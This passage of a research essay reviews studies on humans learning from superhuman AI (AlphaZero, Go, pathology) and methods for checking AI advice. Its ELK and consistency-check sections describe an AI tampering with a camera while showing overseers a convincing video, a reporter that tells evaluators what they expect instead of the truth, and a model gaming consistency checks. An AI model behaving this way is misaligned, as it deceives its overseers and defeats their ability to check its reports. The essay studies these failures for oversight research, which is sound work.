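In phase 3, the same player got a puzzle on this concept wrong. AlphaZero advances a pawn with 18.a4 and keeps pushing it towards Black's pawns to weaken them, rather than immediately winning back material. The grandmaster considered 18.a4 but rejected it because Black can reply by moving a rook to c5 to try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluates the rook as badly placed there and pushes the pawn again. Schut concludes that the grandmaster hadn't learned the concept, perhaps because it is difficult and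 needs more examples.

That is plausible, but the player had a concrete objection to 18.a4, and the study establishes only that AlphaZero disagreed, not that the objection was wrong. We could test the objection by searching the position after the rook move to see whether White has enough compensation for the missing material.

Schut noticed that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their phase 3 comments but then chose something else. Schut calls this overthinking and suspects that the players fell back on familiar strategies. If so, the scores understate what they learned, because they had started to consider moves they would previously have ignored. The researchers could count how often the players mentioned AlphaZero's move in each phase, and an increase would show that the lessons had changed which moves they considered.

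### What counted as a correct answer

The study marked answers against AlphaZero's moves, so higher scores show that the players came to agree with AlphaZero more often, but not that they chose better moves.

Suppose AlphaZero overrates slow regrouping in a certain kind of position. It would choose regrouping moves in the puzzles, and self-play might not expose the error. The grandmasters would learn to play these moves, and their puzzle scores would rise as they did in the study, even though their chess would get worse.

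This probably didn't happen with most of the puzzles, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster and its moves are usually good. But its average strength is a less reliable guide here, because the concepts came from positions where another superhuman version of AlphaZero preferred a different move. We expect AlphaZero to be wrong more often in such positions than in ordinary ones.

The marking may also have been unfair to the players. A position can have several moves of almost equal value, and a player who chose one other than AlphaZero's got no credit. Players may have preferred a different move for practical reasons. In one drawn position in the preprint by Schut and colleagues, a grandmaster called AlphaZero's move wrong in practical terms.

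We could instead use a different engine, Stockfish, to calculate how much each of the players' moves reduced their chance of winning, and compare the average reduction before and after the lessons. If it fell from 4 percentage points to 2, for example, the players would have improved by a measure that doesn't depend on AlphaZero. If they agreed with AlphaZero more often but the average stayed the same, they would probably have learned to imitate its style without playing any better.

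The published data allow only part of this check. Schut and colleagues released all the puzzles, so anyone can search the positions deeply and see whether AlphaZero's moves are best. But the players' answers weren't published, so nobody outside the study can tell whether the players' moves improved.

### Learning one idea or learning from an engine

The study had no control group for the grandmasters and didn't test them on any concept they hadn't studied, so their improvement could have come from something other than the concepts. After an hour with AlphaZero's calculations, a player might expect the next puzzles to have surprising, quiet solutions. Looking for such moves would help the player find more of AlphaZero's choices without understanding any particular idea. The machine pupils, by contrast, had a comparison group that trained on random positions.

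Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and give two replies. The first is that top players already use engines all the time and routinely look for non-obvious moves, so an hour of AlphaZero's analysis should change their habits less than it would a weaker player's. This is reasonable, but even a top player can benefit from knowing what kind of solution to expect, and in a real game nobody tells them that a position contains an idea worth ten minutes of thought.

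The second reply, from Schut's thesis, is that general learning would still be a good result. Chess engines are far better than people, so a player who learns to consider the moves an engine would gains something useful. Schut adds that if the aim is to advance human understanding, people may not need to know exactly what the machine has learned, as long as they learn.

That is a good answer for a chess coach, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a particular explanation is right. If the grandmasters improved because they had learned to consider quiet moves in general, they might have improved just as much after studying any selection of AlphaZero's surprising moves. Their scores would then not be evidence that the plan behind Qc1 is a distinct idea or the reason Qc1 is good.

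## Controls that a teaching study needs

The four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its calculations, but no comparable players studied the same puzzles without the calculations. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard for machine learning that requires this kind of comparison. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe his three levels:

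- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to people, who then do better than people who study the same data on their own.

The ultra-strong level is harder to reach than a gain between two tests. Suppose a class answers 40% of questions correctly before a lesson and 60% afterwards. Another class sees the same examples and answers but gets no lesson, and goes from 40% to 57%. The lesson then added only 3 of the 20 percentage points, and the rest came from practice and the examples. Researchers who use Michie's standard therefore measure the effect of an explanation as

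$$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{alone}}$$

where each $C$ is a group's average score on new material. If $E$ is negative, the explanation did harm.

### A rule that people could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues ran what they call the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, with 43 students who already knew some logic programming. The students read about an imaginary chemistry in which two kinds of reaction turned some substances into others. They also saw ten pairs of substances, each labelled as "exothermic" or not. Under the hidden rule, a pair was exothermic if the first substance led to the second in exactly two steps, using either reaction at each step. A learning program found this rule from the examples.

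One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule themselves, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions. After they saw the program's rule, their average rose to 5.24. Some of that gain could have come from practice, because they had already taken a similar test. A second group of 21 students did an unrelated task first and then saw the rule without trying to find it themselves. They averaged 4.33, so the rule seems to have made a large difference even without practice.

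People can therefore use some ideas they couldn't have found from examples. Experts who have never thought of the plan behind Qc1 might still learn it. But Muggleton and colleagues invented the chemistry, so they knew the rule was right and could mark the answers by it. In a real dispute, if the answers were marked by the taught rule, higher scores would only show that people had learned to follow it.

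### True explanations that made people worse

Even a correct explanation can make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* with the Island Game, a version of noughts and crosses that they disguised because many people already play the original well. Nine territories lie on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

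A program learned a winning strategy in terms of pairs. A pair is two of the three territories in a winning set, with the third still empty. The strategy had three parts:

- To win in one move, complete a set.
- To win in two moves, make two pairs while leaving the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a single pair, so that after the opponent blocks it you can reach a position that wins in two.

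Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, but one group also got text and pictures explaining why the right move won and the wrong one didn't.

The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed 58 whose first scores were close to average, with 29 in each group. The explanations made no clear difference when a win took one move. When it took two, the group with explanations did better than the group that studied alone (p = 0.028), but when it took three, the explanations made people worse (p = 0.005). A cautious correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017, so the evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit.

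Ai and colleagues think the three-move strategy was too long to learn in one session. They measure the difficulty by counting how many different strategies of the same length a learner might have to consider. With $m$ templates for rules, $p$ basic ideas and up to $j$ conditions per rule, the number of strategies with $n$ rules is

$$m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

For the Island Game, $m$ is 4 and $p$ and $j$ are both 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possible strategies by 32. There are 1,024 with two rules, about a million with four and more than 34 billion with seven. The three-move strategy needs seven rules, but the researchers estimated from participants' written descriptions of their play that the online participants could learn about two and a group of students about four.

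Learning only part of a strategy can be worse than learning none of it. Someone who remembers to make a pair, but forgets to check what happens after the opponent blocks it, may choose a move that doesn't help them win. This account fits the results, but the researchers estimated the limits from the same experiment, so they would need to test those limits on new people and tasks.

They also suggest that an explanation helps only if using it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. That would explain why the explanation didn't help people win in one move. Three other trials, which used ordinary noughts and crosses, found no consistent effect. The researchers think that the adults already played too well to improve much and that the information overwhelmed the schoolchildren.

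The strategy was correct throughout, so a drop in performance after a lesson is weak evidence that the lesson was false. If grandmasters played worse after learning the idea behind Qc1, they might have learned only part of it.

### Lessons written by language models

In the Island Game, researchers turned the program's rules into explanations by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step with language models in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. They taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults most evenly, because either result then rules out about half of them.

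The study scored each choice by how much information the test would provide. If the smaller part of the split contains a share $p$ of the possible faults, the expected information in bits is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides about 0.54. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the best test available in each problem scored 1. This is a good way to mark answers because it doesn't depend on whether experts or language models like them.

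The analysis included 144 people, of whom 40 studied alone, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. All three groups got feedback during training, then solved new circuit problems and two related kinds of problem, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. In the analyses planned before the study, neither type of explanation had a significant effect on any of the three tasks.

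The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. In this group, those who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who studied alone (p = 0.046) or read the models' explanations (p = 0.038). The models' explanations were no better than studying alone. These results are less reliable than the planned ones because the researchers divided the participants in several ways after the main tests had found no significant effect. Both groups with explanations also saw extra highlighting in their feedback, so the text may not explain all of the gain over studying alone.

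Three language models, including the two that wrote the explanations, had judged them before the trial. They preferred the model-written explanations to the handwritten ones from earlier teaching studies, including the Island Game, although some of the handwritten ones had helped people learn. The experts' explanations in the circuit study were brief and focused on the main rule, while the models' were longer and more structured. The judges apparently rewarded detail that learners didn't need, and two of them may also have favoured their own writing.

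The researchers used DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the explanations, and newer models may teach better. But anyone using them would still have to test the lessons on people, because a high rating from a language model didn't predict what people learned.

### Testing a description against more than one reply

A chess lesson can seem to work because the test covers only the moves the lesson describes. Cui and colleagues tested for this with 30 university students and 30 puzzles from a children's chess book. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution on the screen, and ten with a description written by OpenAI's o3. The model's input included Stockfish's best moves against up to three replies at each turn. The researchers rotated the puzzles between students so that each puzzle appeared in all three conditions.

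The test looks for the reply that a student handles worst:

1. The student chooses a move.
2. The researchers take up to three of the opponent's best replies, according to Stockfish.
3. The student answers each reply, and Stockfish evaluates the resulting positions.
4. The test continues from the position that is worst for the student, and repeats these steps until the puzzle ends.

For example, a student's answers to three of the opponent's replies might leave the student with winning chances of 80%, 75% and 30%. A test of the main line would record only the 80%, while this test would continue from the 30% position. With human players, the researchers stopped at the first wrong move on the worst branch, so a real opponent might have exploited the student's mistakes further.

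The scores are average winning chances at the end of the puzzles:

| Help on the screen | Up to three replies | Main line only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Book's solution | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| o3's description | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| Best possible score | 0.722 | 0.722 |

On the main line, o3's descriptions gave students 56% of the possible improvement, compared with 45% for the book's solutions. Against several replies, o3's descriptions gave them 27%, compared with 33% for the book's. Testing only the main line would therefore have made o3's descriptions look better than the book's. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.12 to 0.13, so the order might change again in a larger study.

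One puzzle suggests why the book might help more away from the main line. White sacrifices the queen by capturing a knight on d5. If Black takes the queen, a White knight attacks Black's king and queen at once, and White wins Black's queen in return. The book explains the idea in one sentence. o3 listed answers to three replies but called the captured knight a pawn. A student who understands the idea may be able to adapt it to other replies, whereas an error in a list of moves can make the whole list harder to follow.

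Language models were poor substitutes for human students here. When o3 solved the same puzzles, it did better with its own descriptions than with the book's, even against several replies (0.619 versus 0.588). Researchers testing only o3 would have chosen the descriptions that helped people less in the harder test.

Cui and colleagues also gave language models descriptions based only on the names of chess ideas, such as "fork" or "king safety". On a separate set of 100 puzzles, o3 scored 0.622 without help and 0.611 with a list of these names. Its score fell to 0.519 when another model, gpt-oss-120b, turned the names into a description, and to 0.421 after gpt-oss-120b criticised and revised that description. In one puzzle, both models wrote descriptions that recommended illegal captures, because the names didn't specify which moves to play. The names raised gpt-oss-120b's own score on the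 puzzles from 0.195 to 0.320, perhaps because it was a much weaker player to begin with.

The chess explanation "regroup on the queenside" names an idea but doesn't specify which moves to play. If people play badly after reading it, they or their teacher may have filled in the wrong moves. A fair lesson would include the plan, the positions where it applies, and what to do when the opponent tries to stop it.

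The students in this study could read the descriptions while they played, so the results measure how well they followed advice, not what they remembered. Stockfish both recommended the moves and scored the results. That matters little for short tactical puzzles, which Stockfish plays extremely well, but it would matter for a slow plan that Stockfish might misjudge.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players have learned from superhuman programs on a much larger scale than in any experiment. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a strong open-source program became available in early 2017. Move quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older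 ones.

A natural experiment makes it less likely that players improved for reasons other than the program. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the program and didn't improve significantly, while players outside the army did. This comes closer to Michie's standard than a before-and-after comparison, because the soldiers show what happened to players without the program. But soldiers may also have had less time to practise or fewer strong opponents.

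Players may also have learned something more general than a list of good moves. In 2023, Shin and colleagues reported that players made more novel moves after superhuman programs appeared, and that this novelty was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* also reports much more innovation in the openings of games played between 2018 and 2021.

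However, an engine graded the players' decisions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep increase since 2017. It suggests that people may be copying and keeping the programs' solutions. If so, an engine's grades would rise even when people copied its mistakes. For example, players who learned to overrate the safety of large ring-shaped groups, as KataGo does, would get better grades from KataGo but lose more games to anyone who knew how to attack those groups.

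The engines are so much stronger than people that most of the improvement is probably real. A more independent check would be to have players who had access to the engines play similar players who didn't, because the rules of Go decide who wins. Ratings alone might miss the improvement, since they are relative and needn't rise if everyone gets better together.

These studies also can't show which ideas helped. A player who studied thousands of positions with a program could have learned to calculate better, to consider unusual moves, or to play the fifth-line shoulder hit from move 37. To test one idea, researchers have to teach it separately.

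### A tissue feature scored by survival

Researchers have taught pathologists a single feature that a machine found, then used patients' survival to check whether the feature was useful. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the study, which started with a network that predicted from tissue slides how long patients with bowel cancer would survive. The researchers developed the network on 3,652 cases and tested it on two other sets, 1,239 cases from the same years and 738 from later years. Its AUC for five-year survival was about 0.70 and 0.69, respectively.

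Standard clinical features, such as how far the cancer had spread, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers therefore used another network to sort small pieces of the slides into 200 groups by appearance. The amounts of these tissue types in each case accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation. One type had a much higher average risk score than any other. It showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, and the researchers called it the tumour-adipose feature.

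Five people trained to recognise the feature. Each studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more images with feedback, and then classified 200 new ones, half of which had the feature. Two were pathologists, who were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time. The other three were right 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% of the time. All five co-wrote the study, so people who knew less about the feature might have found the task harder.

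The sorting algorithm supplied the correct answers, so this test showed only that people could recognise the algorithm's grouping. They might have learned it even if it were medically useless. Wulczyn and colleagues had separate evidence that it wasn't useless, because the algorithm's own measurement of the feature predicted survival with an AUC of 0.66 in the first set and 0.68 in the second. But people might not measure the feature accurately enough over a whole case to make similar predictions.

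L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested this on new patients. Pathologists learned to score the feature consistently, and their scores separated patients with significantly different risks. That separation is much stronger evidence than agreement with the algorithm, because pathologists could have learned to find a feature unrelated to the disease perfectly and still been unable to tell which patients were likely to die.

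Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) reports what is, to its researchers' knowledge, the first demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. To fully test Michie's standard, the study would also have needed a control group of pathologists who studied the same slides and survival records without being shown the feature. If that group learned to predict survival as well as the pathologists who were shown it, the machine's discovery would have added nothing to the training.

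The feature may also not have been entirely new to pathologists. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compares it with contact between tumour and fat cells that pathologists had noticed themselves. This makes the feature more credible, since people and a machine reached similar ideas in different ways. It also makes the case less like the dispute over Qc1, where the experts' own knowledge suggested that the machine was wrong.

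A larger 2026 study of more than 4,000 patients, *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, found that tumours in direct contact with fat were more common among patients whom the networks rated as high-risk. That helps explain the networks' scores, but survival is better evidence of whether doctors should use the feature. Even a link with survival wouldn't show that the contact makes the cancer more dangerous, or that treating these patients differently would help.

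### A lesson that is plausible but false

A teaching study could use a placebo lesson to find out whether people improve because an idea is true or because the lesson was convincing. The placebo would sound as plausible as the real lesson but teach an idea known to be useless. None of the teaching studies above included one, but Baer and colleagues did something similar when they shifted the highlighting away from the part of the graph that mattered.

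The real lesson for the idea behind Qc1 might be "when an attack has no forcing continuation, regroup on the other side", and the placebo might be "when an attack has no forcing continuation, exchange queens". Before teaching the placebo, researchers would use deep searches to confirm that players gain nothing by following it. They could still illustrate it with a few positions where exchanging queens works. Both lessons should have the same length, number of examples and confident tone. Afterwards, the researchers should tell the players which lesson was false.

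A full study could go like this:

1. Choose two unfamiliar ideas that AlphaZero seems to use. Randomly decide which one each player will study, and keep the other as an untaught idea.
2. Randomly assign players to the real lesson, the placebo, or the same positions and AlphaZero's moves without an explanation.
3. Test everyone before and after on new positions for both ideas. Include positions where the taught plan looks suitable but is bad, so that players who use it everywhere lose points.
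4. Score each move by how much it reduces the player's winning chance, using a deep search by an engine that doesn't share AlphaZero's network. Where a tablebase or a real outcome is available, use that instead.
5. Test everyone again several weeks later, without the lesson materials.

Suppose that after the lessons, the average loss of winning chance per move falls by these numbers of percentage points:

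| Group | Improvement on the taught idea | Improvement on the untaught idea |
|---|---|---|
| Real lesson | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Placebo lesson | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| No explanation | 1.5 | 1.0 |

A study with only the first group would show an improvement of 3.0. But every group improved by 1.0 on the idea they hadn't studied, probably through practice or a general habit of looking for quiet moves. Players who saw AlphaZero's moves without an explanation improved by 1.5 on the taught idea, so the explanation added 1.5, which is the effect needed to meet Michie's standard. The placebo didn't help, so the real lesson probably worked because of what it taught. If the placebo had also produced an improvement of 3.0, extra attention or encouragement would better account for the gain.

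Researchers could also ask players how convincing they found their lesson. If 70% found the real lesson convincing and 65% found the placebo convincing, a player's approval would be very weak evidence that a lesson was true, raising a 50% probability to only about 52%.

Such a study would need more players than Schut and colleagues had. If players' improvements have a standard deviation of 3 points, the study would need about 63 players in each of two groups to detect a difference of 1.5 points between them. Researchers could instead give each player a real lesson about one idea and a placebo lesson about another. This design would need about 32 players in total if the difference between a player's two improvements also has a standard deviation of 3 points. Few top grandmasters would be available, so the study would probably need strong players below that level.

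Using a language model as a tutor would make the lessons more flexible but harder to compare. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a version of AlphaZero that can discuss its ideas with a chess player, find out what the player already understands, and choose puzzles to match. This might work better than an hour of studying calculations without discussion. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that each conversation depends on the person's answers, which makes controlled comparisons and repeat experiments difficult. They also warn that the approach may be unsuitable for a model that deceives its users.

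A placebo lesson that teaches a false idea would be especially useful here, because a tutor that can answer a player's doubts about a true idea may be able to do the same for a false one. The same model should teach both lessons, and an independent engine should score the players' moves.

The later test also matters because a lesson can affect people's choices that day without changing how they normally play. In the Island Game, participants took the final test in the same session as their training, which lasted about an hour. If an improvement lasts several weeks, after players have tried the idea in their own games, they are more likely to have learned something useful.

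### When people fail to learn

If players show no improvement after the real lesson, the idea may be wrong. But the idea may also be too complicated, as the three-move strategy in the Island Game seems to have been, or the lesson may explain it badly. The players may already know it, or the study may be too small to detect an improvement.

A failed lesson is weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being true. A true idea would produce a clear improvement in 40% of studies like this one, and a false idea in 5%. Finding an improvement would then raise the chance that the idea is true to 89%, while finding none would lower it only to 39%.

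Researchers can learn more from a failure by checking whether the players understood the lesson. They could show players new positions and ask which move follows from the taught plan, whether or not the players agree with it. If most players can't answer, the experiment hasn't tested the idea. If they answer correctly but those moves are no better than the ones they would have chosen anyway, the idea is in doubt. If the players clearly understood the lesson, a true idea might produce an improvement in 80% of studies instead of 40%. A failure would then lower the chance that the idea is true from 50% to about 17%.

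A study can also train a weaker network on the examples it shows people. Schut and colleagues found that weaker versions of AlphaZero could learn from examples of its ideas. If the weaker network improves by an independent measure but people don't, the examples probably contain something useful that the lesson didn't convey. If neither improves, that is somewhat stronger evidence against the idea than people's failure alone, although both may have needed more examples.

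Even a successful lesson doesn't show that AlphaZero used the idea. Researchers would still need to test that by intervening on the network.

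## Decisions whose correctness cannot be checked directly

For some disputed decisions there is no engine to consult, the outcome arrives too late to help, and the idea is too large to teach. Long-range plans and policy advice often have all three problems.

Suppose a model with a good record in coastal planning recommends that a country stop repairing a sea wall and let a salt marsh grow in its place. Its explanation is that the marsh will trap enough mud to rise with the sea, and will protect the nearby town more cheaply than the wall over 60 years. The country's engineers say the marsh will drown. No solver can determine who is right, and the outcome won't be clear until the 2080s. Early results could mislead, because a good plan may look bad for ten years. The forecast may also depend on thousands of connected estimates, whereas online players of the Island Game could learn roughly two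 rules in a session.

Researchers can still intervene on the model to test whether the explanation is faithful. But the model may have inferred more about the marsh than its explanation includes, so it would help if researchers could question it and get honest answers.

### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out this problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI then carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet produce a video that looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor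 has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the AI to report such facts.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

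- The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

If people are right in every training case, the two reporters give identical answers, so their scores can't tell us which one we have.

In a hypothetical example, a model has the right answer to 1,000 planning decisions, and the experts are right about 900 of them.

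| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the experts are right (900 decisions) | 900 | 900 |
| Correct answers where the experts are wrong (100 decisions) | 100 | 0 |
| Answers the experts approve (all 1,000 decisions) | 900 | 1,000 |

If the experts grade only the 900 decisions they are right about, both reporters get the same score. If they grade all 1,000, the human simulator scores 100 points higher, although it is wrong 100 times and the direct translator is never wrong. Even a few mistakes by the experts are enough to give the human simulator the higher score. If they grade 900 decisions they feel sure about and are wrong on five, the human simulator scores 900 and the direct translator 895.

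In the same way, choosing explanations by expert approval generally removes the ones that would correct the experts. In the earlier example, the expert was right in only 16 of 212 disagreements. Discarding every explanation the expert rejected would filter out some bad ones, since real models also make mistakes, but it would also remove 196 that could have corrected the expert. Experts sometimes change their minds, so a few corrections would survive.

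Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved two formal versions of the problem. In the first, the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, so any agent fully capable at the training task will copy the evaluator's judgement instead of answering honestly. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and training may still produce the copying agent. For example, if an engineer labels every piece of code correctly in training, the agent could learn to answer either "is this code correct?" or "would the engineer call it correct?" The answers differ only for code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

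The second theorem shows that training may go wrong, but not how likely that is. It covers only training that treats equally capable agents alike, so it may not apply to methods that use information about the model's internals.

### Attempts to get an honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to penalise the human simulator, such as preferring simpler reporters. Simulating a person requires a model of what people believe, while translating seems to need only a kind of dictionary. But if the predictor is large and strange enough, the dictionary could be more complicated than the model of the person. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could also get that reward, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories a person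 would find possible.

Christiano guessed in 2021 there was perhaps a 50% chance of a solution that works even in the worst case. None of the later proposals here guarantees an honest reporter. *returning to arc*, a post by the returning executive director of ARC, describes ARC's agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do and using them to detect misalignment.

Another approach is to train without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that a language model can predict from one another. One test was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The method reached 80%, as good as using the correct labels, while using the annotators' labels failed to bring out the model's full ability.

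The method works only if the right idea is already prominent in the model. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found a more worrying failure with political statements. They asked for factual accuracy, but the labels from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Someone using such a method on policy advice could get labels that are consistent but reflect the advice's political leaning instead of its accuracy.

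*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on evaluators of different quality, then asking it for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. Nobody can supply examples from an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model extrapolating in the right direction.

Reading the model's internals is probably more promising, because *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that a supervisor with limited resources who sees only text can't distinguish honest answers from plausible inventions. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that a weaker model was better at finding a secret researchers had trained into a stronger model when it also had information from the stronger model's internals. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training language models to answer questions about another model's activations.

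But these descriptions need checking too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. In a related method, one model describes activations in words and another reconstructs them from the description. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions include false claims about the text the model was reading, and more training doesn't make these less frequent.

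### Related answers that have to fit together

We can sometimes prove that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose the coastal model gives the marsh a 30% chance of surviving until 2050 and a 40% chance of surviving until 2080. A marsh that survives until 2080 has also survived until 2050, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. They look for questions whose correct answers must satisfy some relation, and test whether the model's answers satisfy it too. If two answers $a$ and $b$ should both equal an unknown value $y$, then

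$$\max(|a-y|,\,|b-y|)\;\ge\;\frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

For example, if a chess engine evaluates two equivalent positions at 0.6 and −0.2, at least one evaluation is off by 0.4 or more.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, whose evaluations run from −1 to 1, with searches of 400 positions. Swapping the two sides' positions shouldn't change the evaluation for the player to move. After a move, the evaluation's sign has to be reversed because the other player is now to move. With that adjustment, playing the only legal move shouldn't change the evaluation, and playing Leela's own recommended move should change it very little. If the board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the evaluation either.

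| Check | Positions tested | Evaluations differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move let White force checkmate, and Leela's estimate fell to 0% after it was played. When the researchers searched for rotated boards that Leela misjudged, they found up to nine times as many large failures as with random positions.

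The forecasting tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now old models. The researchers measured each inconsistency on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
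| Bayes' rule, $P(A\mid B)P(B)=P(B\mid A)P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact this model treated as most important, half of its "no violation" predictions reversed.

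These checks can prove that there is an error, but not that an answer is correct. A program that called every chess position a draw would pass all four chess checks. A human simulator would also pass if it copied a person whose beliefs were wrong but consistent. In the marsh example, the model could lower its 2080 figure to 25% and become consistent without becoming more accurate.

Training a model to pass consistency checks could make the checks less useful. Christiano and colleagues considered using consistency as a training signal but worried that a bad reporter would learn to play a "look consistent game". Fluri and colleagues found that fixing one inconsistency doesn't necessarily fix others. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong inconsistencies between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to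 68.6%. It is therefore better to keep some checks out of training.

### Whether Leela searched enough to count as superhuman

Some chess players objected that Leela isn't superhuman when it searches only a few hundred positions, so its failures are weak evidence about superhuman play. This matters because Leela is much less consistent without search. Playing its recommended move then changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions, compared with 0.2% when it searched 400 positions.

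Leela is probably stronger than the objection assumes. A rough estimate gives a 2021 version a rating of about 3000 when it searches 100 positions and 3300 when it searches 1,000, while no human has reached 2900. One player who had raised the objection online later accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with several hundred positions. Some failures also remained with more search. At 3,200 positions, playing the recommended move still changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.03% of cases, or about 120 in 400,000. Stockfish, set to play at about the same strength as Leela with 400 positions, also failed each of the four kinds of check in some positions.

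But the objection is right that a failure applies only to the search that produced it. In one of the published examples, the same player got the winning move in both versions of the position with a search of about 12,000 positions, which takes a few seconds. If AlphaZero chose Qc1 with a large search, a consistency check on that evaluation should use an equally large one. The rotated boards are also weaker evidence than the others, because the researchers generated them at random and such positions hardly ever occur in real games.

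### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that the judge won't need to understand the whole argument, because each debater will point out the other's worst mistake.

Suppose the marsh forecast comes from a calculation with 1,024 steps. The critic says the result is wrong, so the supporter gives the intermediate result after step 512. If the critic accepts that number, the mistake must be in the second half, and if not, in the first. After ten rounds of halving, the debaters disagree about a single step, perhaps how much mud the river carried last year. The engineers can measure that without understanding the other 1,023 steps.

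This works only if the reasoning divides into steps that a judge can check one at a time. The step at issue in the Qc1 dispute might be the network's evaluation of a quiet position, which doesn't divide any further. A debater can also hide a mistake in what researchers call an obfuscated argument, one so tangled that nobody can find the mistake. Christiano and colleagues think that debate wouldn't solve ELK even if it worked as intended, because a network may learn things in training that would take far more work to explain in steps people can follow than to learn.

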